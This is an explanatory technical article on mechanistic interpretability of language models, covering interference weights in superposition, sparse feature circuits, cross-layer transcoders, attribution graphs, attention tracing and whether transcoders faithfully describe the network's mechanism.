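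The researchers then retrained the model with a different random seed, which changed both its starting weights and its sample of training data. The real weights were clearly positive in both models. The interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other, so a pair of features could have a positive weight in one and a negative weight in the other. The theory predicts this because both models had to learn the same circuit but could arrange the features' directions differently.

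Longer training made the interference weights more orderly but did not remove them. The real weights in the two models then agreed perfectly, while the interference weights still did not. In other fully trained models, the pattern depended on how often features were active. When features were active 25 per cent of the time, the weights took the values expected if features were arranged in pentagons. At 0.1 per cent there was no clean geometry, but the interference weights did not exceed a certain maximum. This would suit a ReLU with a bias, because one constant could then remove all the positive interference from a single active feature.

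The identity circuit was too easy in one respect, because a researcher could find the real weights just by picking the largest. To get a harder case, Olah and colleagues replaced it with a random circuit:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

The table A contained the ideal weights between 128 input features and 128 output features. It had eight blocks of 16 features each, with no connections between blocks. Within a block, about a tenth of the possible connections existed, with random weights between 0 and 1. That gives roughly 205 real connections out of 16,384. The constant v was −0.1 for every output, and each input feature was active 30 per cent of the time. The model had to imitate this circuit through only 16 dimensions, with separate matrices for compressing the input and producing the output:

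h = W_down x

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b)

The virtual weights are the entries of W_up W_down. In this model, the real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size, and the real weights tended to be smaller than their ideal values.

The researchers had to search for settings that gave this result. With some circuits, two training runs always reached the same arrangement, so comparing them revealed nothing. With others, the two runs represented completely different connections. The block structure helped, but the researchers couldn't find settings that kept all the properties they wanted in fully trained models. The model therefore shows that interference can hide real weights of similar size, but not that it usually does.

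Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rebuilt the model from its description, with one change, and reproduced its main patterns. They fixed the compressing matrix at the start and trained only the output matrix, because only this version matched the original consistently across different training settings. Needing this change suggests that the details of the original result are somewhat fragile. The reproduction also shows that interference weights can arise when a network doesn't learn how to compress its inputs.

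### Two definitions of interference

In these toy models, Olah and colleagues could define interference in two ways. One definition compares each virtual weight with its ideal value:

interference = observed weight − ideal weight

The other removes the weight and measures what happens to the loss:

ΔL = loss without the weight − loss with the weight

If ΔL is positive, the weight was helping. If it is zero or negative, the weight is interference.

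Both definitions give the same answer for the triangle. The weight of −0.5 from feature 1 to output 2 would ideally be zero. Removing it changes nothing when only feature 1 is active, because the ReLU already sets output 2 to zero. When features 1 and 2 are both active, removing it raises output 2 from 0.5 to the correct value of 1. So removing the weight can only lower the loss.

The definitions give different answers when one interference weight cancels another. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together wrongly activate output 2, which lies between them. If feature 4 is also active, its weight of −0.809 to output 2 cancels the error. This weight would be zero in the ideal circuit, so by that comparison all of it is interference. But removing it would raise the loss on this input. The weight raises the loss when features 2 and 4 are both active. With sparse features, such pairs are more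 common than the three-feature case, so the weight is harmful on average. With different data, it could be helpful on average.

In the toy model with two sets of features that never occurred together, features within a set excited one another on average and inhibited those in the other set. When the researchers separated this broad pattern from the individual weights and removed it, the loss rose. The pattern wasn't part of the identity circuit and helped only by reducing the damage from other interference weights, so it counted as useful when judged by its effect on the loss but not when compared with the ideal circuit. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) likewise treats interference as noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated, but finds that it can be constructive in other cases.

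Removing weights one at a time can also mislead. Suppose two features are always active together, and their interference weights to a third feature are +0.3 and −0.3. When the third feature is active, the two contributions cancel. Removing either weight alone creates an error, so both appear helpful, but removing both changes nothing. Arora and colleagues criticise the measure because it leaves out such joint effects. In their version of the toy model, they remove weights in groups of different sizes and measure the loss for each group.

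The definitions also treat useful weights differently. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7, the definition based on ideal weights counts the difference of −0.3 as interference, even though the connection is helpful. The definition based on loss counts the whole connection as helpful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the loss because it aims to classify the individual weights in a model rather than estimate a hidden set of ideal ones.

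Estimating the ideal weights of a real model would be difficult. Researchers could build a larger network with one unit per feature, use the virtual weights as its ordinary weights, and train it further. In principle, the interference weights would disappear, because the larger network would not have to compress anything. But the features would not be perfectly clean, so some interference might remain useful. Training could also change the features themselves or add connections that the original model never had. The larger network might even introduce new superposition to use its extra capacity.

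Applying either definition takes a lot of computation. Olah and colleagues report training cross-layer transcoders with tens of millions of features, and even 10 million features have 100 trillion possible pairs. Comparing the weights with their ideals would mean storing and training all of the weights, and measuring the loss would mean testing each one separately. Their note therefore also tries some ways to filter the weights that take less computation.

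### Signs of interference in a language model

The toy models were an attempt to explain patterns that Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer language model in 2023. That team had calculated the virtual weights from each sparse autoencoder feature to every token in the vocabulary. These logit weights measure how much an active feature raises or lowers each token's score, or logit. A feature affects the scores through the MLP layer's output and then the residual stream, where features are packed more densely, so interference could enter at both stages.

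One feature responded to Hebrew text. Most of its logit weights were clustered around zero, but a much smaller group, for Hebrew characters and pieces of their computer encoding, were strongly positive. The histogram from the identity circuit had much the same shape.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data with a different random seed. For a feature that responded to Arabic script, they found a counterpart in the second model whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. Both features had large positive weights to Arabic script tokens, but their weights to other tokens were fairly unrelated. Bricken and colleagues suggested that these other weights would ideally be zero but that superposition prevented this.

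The identity circuit gave the same result when Olah and colleagues compared two seeds, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Two language models could also learn different connections that are both useful. The researchers also trained a separate autoencoder for each model, so the matched features may have differed slightly. Showing that a particular weight is interference requires measuring its effect on the loss.

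The most troublesome case was a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Tokens that occur almost only in base64 had large positive weights, as expected, but no clear gap separated them from the central group. The right-hand side of that group contained tokens that were neutral or slightly associated with base64, mixed with what seemed to be interference.

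Bricken and colleagues attributed the overlap to how tokens are used. A token either belongs to Arabic script or it doesn't, but almost any short run of English letters can appear in base64. The token "fr", for instance, is also a common abbreviation for French. Because the model also predicts "fr" in other contexts, the base64 feature may need to raise the token's score only a little, so a small weight can be correct.

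This is why researchers can't remove interference just by dropping small weights. Suppose a feature has real connections to 50 of the 4,096 tokens in a vocabulary, with weights spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.4, and interference adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.06 to every weight. Keeping only weights above 0.25 removes almost all the interference, but also about half the real connections. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 restores most of the real connections, but also lets in roughly 190 that are only interference.

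## How is computation traced across layers on a single prompt?

Researchers can avoid much of the problem of telling real connections from interference by studying one prompt at a time. Nearly all of a model's features are inactive on any given token, and an inactive feature contributes nothing to later features, however large its virtual weights are. Researchers use this fact to draw attribution graphs, whose nodes include the features active on the prompt and whose edges show how much each one contributed to later features and to the output.

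### Early circuits from sparse autoencoders

Attribution graphs grew out of attempts to connect the features of sparse autoencoders. Suppose researchers train one autoencoder on the activations entering an MLP layer and another on the activations leaving it. A feature on the input side usually affects many neurons, and a feature on the output side combines many neurons. Each neuron applies its own nonlinearity, so no single weight describes the connection between the two features.

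Suppose an earlier feature affects a ReLU neuron through a weight of 0.5, and the neuron affects a later feature through a weight of 0.8. While the neuron is active, increasing the earlier feature by 1 raises the later one by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If other features have pushed the neuron's input far below zero, the same increase has no effect. With thousands of neurons, the strength of the connection between the two features depends on which neurons are active, and therefore on the whole prompt.

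Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, accepted this dependence and measured connections on particular inputs. They compared pairs of phrases that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For the first phrase, they took the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", then asked how much this difference would change if one feature had the strength it has in the second phrase. Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the changes from gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each activation changes slightly.

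estimated effect = gradient × (strength in the second phrase − strength in the first)

If a feature for plural nouns has strength 0 in the first phrase and 3 in the second, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1.5. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the features. This estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues combined gradients from ten points between the two strengths. They estimated the effects of connections in a similar way and kept only the features and connections with large effects.

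In Pythia-70M, a small language model, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of it. This comparison overstates the advantage of features, because some nodes in the feature circuits were autoencoder errors, the parts of the activations that the features did not reconstruct. One error node can hold far more information than one neuron, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

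The circuits still had a practical use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which profession and gender matched perfectly, and the classifier relied heavily on gender. Removing the features in its circuit that a person judged irrelevant to the task raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent.

A gradient describes a connection only for the input on which researchers measure it. Suppose, as Dunefsky and colleagues do, that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt. The measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but no longer explains any single prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues turned to transcoders for this reason. *Automatically Identifying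 Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also uses transcoders, because an MLP layer's dense, nonlinear computation makes it hard to attribute a feature to a few earlier ones. A transcoder's features replace the layer's neurons, so researchers no longer have to trace a connection through thousands of separate nonlinearities.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues based their attribution graphs on a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features has one encoder, which reads the residual stream at a single layer, and several decoders, which write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If Eₖ holds the encoders at layer k, and Dⱼₖ holds the decoders from layer j to layer k, then

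feature strengths at layer k = JumpReLU(Eₖ × residual stream at layer k)

predicted MLP output at layer k = sum over layers j ≤ k of (Dⱼₖ × feature strengths at layer j)

The JumpReLU function sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖predicted MLP output − actual MLP output‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over features of tanh(c × decoder length × feature strength)

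The reconstruction loss falls as predictions become more accurate, and the sparsity loss falls as fewer features are used to make them. The tanh function rises at first and then levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the sparsity penalty however strong it is. The penalty is therefore roughly λ times the number of active features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two losses, and c sets how soon the penalty levels off. The penalty includes the length of all a feature's decoders taken together, so training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking the feature's strength and lengthening its decoders.

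The extra decoders make the graphs shorter. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so later layers have to amplify old information to keep new information from obscuring it. If each layer has a separate transcoder, this amplification appears as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1. For an analogy about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. But the shorter graph can also hide steps that the model takes. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, which the cross-layer version did not show.

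Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer language model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoders averaged 88 active features per token in the small model and 235 in Haiku. The researchers estimate that training 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and that training 5 million for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours.

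### Replacement models

To build a replacement model, researchers replace the outputs of all the MLP layers with the transcoder's predictions and leave the attention layers unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original was correct but less than 80 per cent confident, which excluded the easiest tokens. Even so, a replacement that disagrees this often can't fully explain the original. Errors in early layers also change the inputs to later layers, and the transcoder wasn't trained on these altered inputs.

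To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model and record the transcoder's error at every layer and token position. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that adding these errors back restores the original MLP outputs. They also record each head's attention pattern, which is how strongly the head draws on each position, and the factors by which the model rescales each layer's input from the residual stream. They then treat the errors, attention patterns, and rescaling factors as constants.

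Freezing the attention patterns makes the attention layers linear. An attention head has a QK ("query" and "key") circuit, which determines where it attends, and an OV ("output" and "value") circuit, which determines what it copies from there. Only the QK circuit is nonlinear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, freezes the result of the QK circuit while information still flows through the OV circuit. The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that determine whether each feature is active.

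On the traced prompt, every activation and logit of the local replacement model matches the original exactly, because Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the features missed. The match is therefore not evidence that the features describe the right steps. They compare the local model to an approximation of a curve around one point, which becomes less accurate further away. To test whether a graph is true of the original model, they change features in that model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

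### Edges as activation times weight

The nodes of an attribution graph are active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, transcoder errors, and likely output tokens. As in the earlier calculation for transcoder features, the edge from an active feature s to a later node t is the strength of s multiplied by the virtual weight from s to t. Here, though, the virtual weight is a sum over every path from s to t, whether the path runs straight along the residual stream or passes through one or more attention heads. Since a cross-layer feature writes to several layers, the sum also includes everything that s writes before the layer where t reads. The part of the sum from straight paths is the same on every prompt, but the part from paths through heads changes because it depends on where the heads attend.

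Suppose a feature on an early token has strength 2, and two heads carry its output to a later position. The first head gives the early token an attention weight of 0.5, and the feature's output, after the head transforms it, has an inner product of 1.2 with the target's encoder. This path contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to the virtual weight. The second head has an attention weight of 0.25 and an inner product of −0.4, so it contributes −0.1. The virtual weight is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the edge is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

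The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied. If this feature's other edges were 0.7 and −0.4, the total would be 1.3, and the feature would be active at strength 1.3 if its threshold were lower than that. The graph accounts for the feature's whole input on the prompt, although part of that input may come from errors. Researchers calculate all the edges into one node with a single backward pass through the frozen model, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features rather than the number of pairs.

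### Why most interference disappears

Multiplying by the source feature's strength removes most interference weights, because that strength is usually zero. With 88 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 880 feature nodes, which form fewer than 800,000 pairs, compared with 100 trillion for all 10 million features. Suppose, as before, that interference has produced a virtual weight of 0.12 from a tennis feature to a cooking feature. On a recipe that doesn't mention tennis, the edge is 0 × 0.12 = 0, so researchers don't have to decide whether the weight is real.

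If the prompt mentions both subjects and the tennis feature has strength 5, the edge from the tennis feature to the cooking feature is 0.6. The edge belongs in the graph because the cooking feature did receive that input. But the graph can't show whether the connection is useful or is a by-product of superposition that happened to matter on this prompt. Researchers may not need to know that to explain this one output, but they do need to know it before concluding that the tennis feature generally promotes the cooking feature.

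The remaining interference can be substantial. In a network with 256 dimensions, chance overlaps have a typical size of about 0.06. If 88 active features of strength 1 each had a random connection of that size to the same target, their contributions would partly cancel but typically still total about 0.56. Thresholds remove much of this interference. If it isn't enough to activate a feature, that feature and all the edges into it stay out of the graph.

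This approach is limited to explaining one prompt at a time. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath et al., 2025), a joint report by five organisations that had rebuilt or extended the method, describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model calculates 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To learn that, researchers have to compare many graphs or return to the weights, where interference is again a problem.

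### Pruning and coverage

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune the edges that matter least to the output. Before pruning, they take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges entering the same node. The result is the source node's share of the target node's input. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it.

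Suppose feature A supplies 40 per cent of feature B's input, and B supplies 50 per cent of the input to the output token. The path through B gives A an influence of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If A also has a direct edge worth 0.1, its total influence is 0.3. For the whole graph, researchers put the shares in a table S and calculate

total influence = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

where S² covers all two-step paths, S³ covers all three-step paths, and I is the identity matrix. A feature that strongly inhibits the answer counts as much as one that promotes it, because the calculation ignores signs.

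By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. They chose these thresholds by hand to make the graphs small enough to read. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also limits the calculation in advance to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, so that the graph fits in memory.

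Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than unexplained errors. The values in the table are for transcoders with 10 million features on the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues list them beside an example in which the model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", so the values may not be averages.

| Score | What it measures | Cross-layer transcoder | Separate transcoders |
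|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens, not errors, with influential nodes counting for more | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | Share of the influence on the output that leads all the way back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from features or tokens, only 64 per cent of the influence remains after two steps back and 51 per cent after three. Shorter paths probably also explain why the cross-layer transcoder has a much higher replacement score even though its completeness is almost the same.

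Pruning lowers the scores further. On a similar acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95 per cent left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a threshold of 70 per cent left 27 nodes and 0.58. A diagram small enough to read at a glance therefore omits much of what the transcoder captured.

None of these scores measures how well the replacement model works by itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of how well the transcoder reconstructs MLP outputs, and treats agreement between the replacement and original models' final predictions separately. An experiment in a joint report by Lindsey and colleagues supports the distinction. Researchers trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. This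 reduced the difference from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG", a single token. The acronym is fictional, so the model had to build it from the words.

The graph has three main paths, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. The researchers therefore treated them as one unit, called a supernode.

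Attention heads carry information from "Digital" to the end of the prompt, where it activates features for saying D as the first of the remaining letters. In the same way, "Analytics" leads to features for saying A in second place, and "Group" to features for saying G in third. The "Digital" and "Analytics" paths feed into features for saying "DA". All three paths then contribute to a feature for saying "DAG", which raises that token's score. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, and so do features that detect an unfinished acronym.

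The researchers tested this account by reversing the strength of each group of features in the original model. Reversing the features for any of the three words weakened the features for that word's initial, and reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA". The tests kept the attention patterns fixed, as the graph does.

Supernodes make such graphs much easier to read, but researchers form them by hand, and the right grouping depends on the prompt. The features are often more specific than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature for saying "during". No feature was active on all twelve. Graphs from different prompts are hard to combine because the same step may involve different features in each.

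In the acronym graph, the word "National" has very little influence on the output, although the N in the prompt stands for it. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain.

### What frozen attention leaves out

A graph built with frozen attention patterns shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. This matters little for the acronym, where most of the interesting work is combining the letters. It matters more on prompts where the main part of the task is choosing the right token to attend to.

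Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. In effect, these edges show that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. But "visiting" and "sad" also appeared earlier, and the graph doesn't show why the attention heads attended to "Sally" instead.

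Researchers already understood the general mechanism from work on small transformers, where they called the attention heads responsible "induction heads". In Anthropic's July 2025 research notes, Olah describes it in terms of features. An earlier head records at each position which token came before, so the position of "Sally" also stores "the previous token was Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head attends to the position with that information, and its OV circuit turns the feature for "Sally" into one for saying "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a step backwards here, because older methods could explain this match.

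The gap is more serious when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answered B. The graph traced the answer to features on the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, which is the interesting part of the computation.

### Tracing attention through pairs of features

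Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain why heads attend where they do. A head calculates an attention score from the residual stream at two positions. The current position supplies the query, and the earlier one supplies the key:

attention score = (stream at the query position)ᵀ × W × (stream at the key position)

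Here W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors. The contribution of one pair is

(strength of query feature) × (strength of key feature) × (their weight under W)

If a query feature has strength 2, a key feature has strength 3, and their weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the attention score. Researchers can then rank the pairs by the size of their contributions. A pair adds nothing if either feature is inactive, so this calculation avoids most interference, as an ordinary edge does. The number of pairs still grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions.

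Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which attention heads carried each edge. In a graph built from transcoders, an edge may skip many layers and pass through several heads in succession. With 16 heads per layer, a signal has 17 ways through each attention layer, counting the one that bypasses the heads. Over ten layers that gives about 2 trillion routes, even without counting the different token positions the signal could visit. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, and they can calculate how much each head contributes. This method loses the transcoder's main advantage, because edges through MLP layers again depend on gradients, as in sparse feature circuits, and may hold only for the prompt being traced.

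For the Aunt Sally prompt, the method found that some heads match a feature for first names at the query position with a feature for titles at the key position, and carry information about "Aunt" to "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of these heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

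In the multiple-choice question, certain attention heads attend to features for a correct answer, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. As a test, weakening those features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer accordingly. The analysis did not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

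The method also helped explain why Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graphs for both questions traced the answer to similar features on "banana", so those features didn't explain the difference. The difference came from two sets of attention heads. One set attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and the other does so when they clash. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. The same heads seem to help check simple sums. An ordinary attribution graph would have missed the mechanism, because the difference between a right and a wrong answer lies in where the heads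 attend.

A token's attention score doesn't fully determine how much a head attends to it, however, because the head converts its scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight therefore also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", researchers may need to know why it didn't attend to "visiting". The method calculates the relevant scores but can't automatically pick out the important ones.

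### Attention superposition

The pairs are also hard to interpret if individual heads are the wrong units. In attention superposition, a model spreads one attention function over several heads, and each head takes part in several functions. Reading one head's QK circuit could then be as misleading as reading a single polysemantic neuron, which takes part in several features.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, proposes Lorsa, a replacement for attention layers. Lorsa has many more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active at each position, and each head writes along a single direction. The team couldn't simplify the QK circuits as much, because performance fell when they reduced the number of dimensions. This suggests that choosing where to attend involves several dimensions. They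 therefore kept the original number and had groups of heads share QK weights.

OpenMOSS later combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models, dated to February 2026 in the release notes for its *Llamascopium*. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could generate such graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. The graphs show transcoder features as circles and attention features as triangles. For each attention feature, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a list of the query features, key features and query-key pairs that contributed most to where it attends.

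Other researchers explain attention without a replacement model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the query-key space into a few interpretable parts and attributes high attention scores to features that align in them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a single run of the model to identify the signals that cause a head to attend to a token. These methods avoid transcoder errors but don't break down the computation in the MLP layers. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still say that circuit tracing usually replaces the MLP layers and keeps the model's own attention.

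### Error nodes and suppressed features

An error node has edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. On some prompts this blocks the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write a program that steals passwords, with much of the request in scrambled spelling and random capitals, and the model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what in the request had led to the refusal. Such text is rare in a transcoder's training data, so the transcoder's predictions on it are likely to be poor. This is a problem for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that need explaining. Lindsey and colleagues report that errors were also common enough to block the important circuits in many of their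 graphs.

A larger transcoder can reduce the errors, but a standard attribution graph would still include only active features, and sometimes a feature matters because it is inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. When the model confidently answers a question about Michael Jordan, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph leaves them out.

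Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they suspect that it matters, but they have tens of millions to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focusing on features active on at least one of the two. They also suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. Both approaches depend on finding a change that turns the missing feature on. Ignoring inactive features removes most interference from the graph, but it also removes the connections that keep those features off.

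## Can a traced circuit misdescribe the network?

An attribution graph shows how a replacement model reaches an output, but the original network may reach the same output by different steps. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it describes the steps the network itself takes. Transcoder training doesn't guarantee mechanistic faithfulness, because the loss depends only on how accurately the transcoder predicts the MLP outputs and how few features it uses.

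*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows that a transcoder can make accurate predictions without finding the correct features, using a test model whose true features are known. The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.01, but the directions its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The average similarity for sparse autoencoders was lower, at 0.465.

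### A feature for a repeated input

In his 2025 note on faithfulness, Olah constructed a simple case in which a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The correct description has two features per number, one for positive values and one for negative values. Each number in the training data was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the correct features.

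Olah then added an input p, whose first three numbers are 1 and whose others are all 0, and repeated it until it made up 5 per cent of the data. The network has no special mechanism for p. It handles the three 1s separately, as it would on any other input. But the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p and writes all three 1s at once. A feature with this strength would do the job:

strength = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

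On p, the feature's strength is 1, and it adds 1 to each of the first three outputs. The feature stays inactive if only one of the three numbers is nonzero. The transcoder's ordinary features for these numbers also changed, so they were no longer active on p.

The transcoder learns the shortcut because of the sparsity penalty. The correct description of p uses three active features, and the shortcut uses one. If each active feature adds about the same penalty, the shortcut lowers the penalty by about twice that amount every time p appears. The total reduction therefore grows with both the strength of the penalty and the frequency of p. Olah varied both and found that their product determined whether the extra feature formed.

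Real models probably memorise some of their training data, and a transcoder should then have features for that data. But a researcher who looks only at such a feature can't tell whether the network memorised the data or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the slopes

The network and the transcoder agree on p itself, but they respond differently to small changes in it. With the feature above, raising x₁ slightly at p has these effects:

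| | Change in y₁ | Change in y₂ | Change in y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, if x₁ rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Transcoder, if x₁ rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A layer's Jacobian records the slope of each output with respect to each input. In a ReLU layer, each active neuron contributes a grid of numbers, made by multiplying each of its output weights by each of its input weights, and the Jacobian is the sum of these grids. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the Jacobian, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights. It therefore shows what the weights do on a given input without depending on these arbitrary details.

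Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians:

penalty = ‖J_network − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Calculating every entry would take a lot of computation, so he multiplied both Jacobians by the same random vector and compared the results. On average, this gives the same penalty, apart from a constant factor. The penalty removed the feature for p, but the ordinary features for its three numbers remained slightly distorted.

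A transcoder can partly avoid a sparsity penalty based on total activation strength by using features with large weights and very negative biases. Such a feature can contribute a steep slope while barely being active, so it adds little to the penalty. Olah found that a penalty closer to a count of active features helped significantly.

Superposition creates a further problem, because a transcoder that matched the network's Jacobian exactly would also reproduce superposition's side effects. Suppose one active feature is spread over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for the active feature and nine weak ones for the other things. Researchers want the transcoder to copy only the strong component. If each weak component were 0.3 times as strong as the main one, a transcoder that did this would have a cosine similarity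 of 1/√(1 + 9 × 0.09), or about 0.74, with the true Jacobian. A score below 1 therefore doesn't necessarily indicate an error, and nobody knows what score a correct transcoder should get.

Even so, the scores for real language models are worryingly low. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared transcoders' Jacobians with the original ones in the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues had used. The similarity seemed to fall as the transcoders grew larger. One limitation is that a transcoder with 50 active features can have at most 50 independent components in its Jacobian. The researchers got higher scores from a replacement layer in which each active unit applies a whole linear transformation instead of writing a single direction, though they describe these results as incomplete.

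In Google's Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a similarity of only about 0.3 between how a transcoder and the layer it replaces respond to small changes. Almost all of that similarity came from transcoder features that closely copied single neurons. The other features helped predict the layer's output, but together they reached a similarity of only about 0.05. Most of them also differed between two transcoders trained from different random starting points, which makes it less likely that they correspond to parts of the network's own mechanism.

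### A transcoder that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way, because their features can write to later layers as well as their own. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network by hand to show this. It takes four inputs, each either 1 for true or −1 for false, and calculates

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

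XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two MLP layers. The first has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

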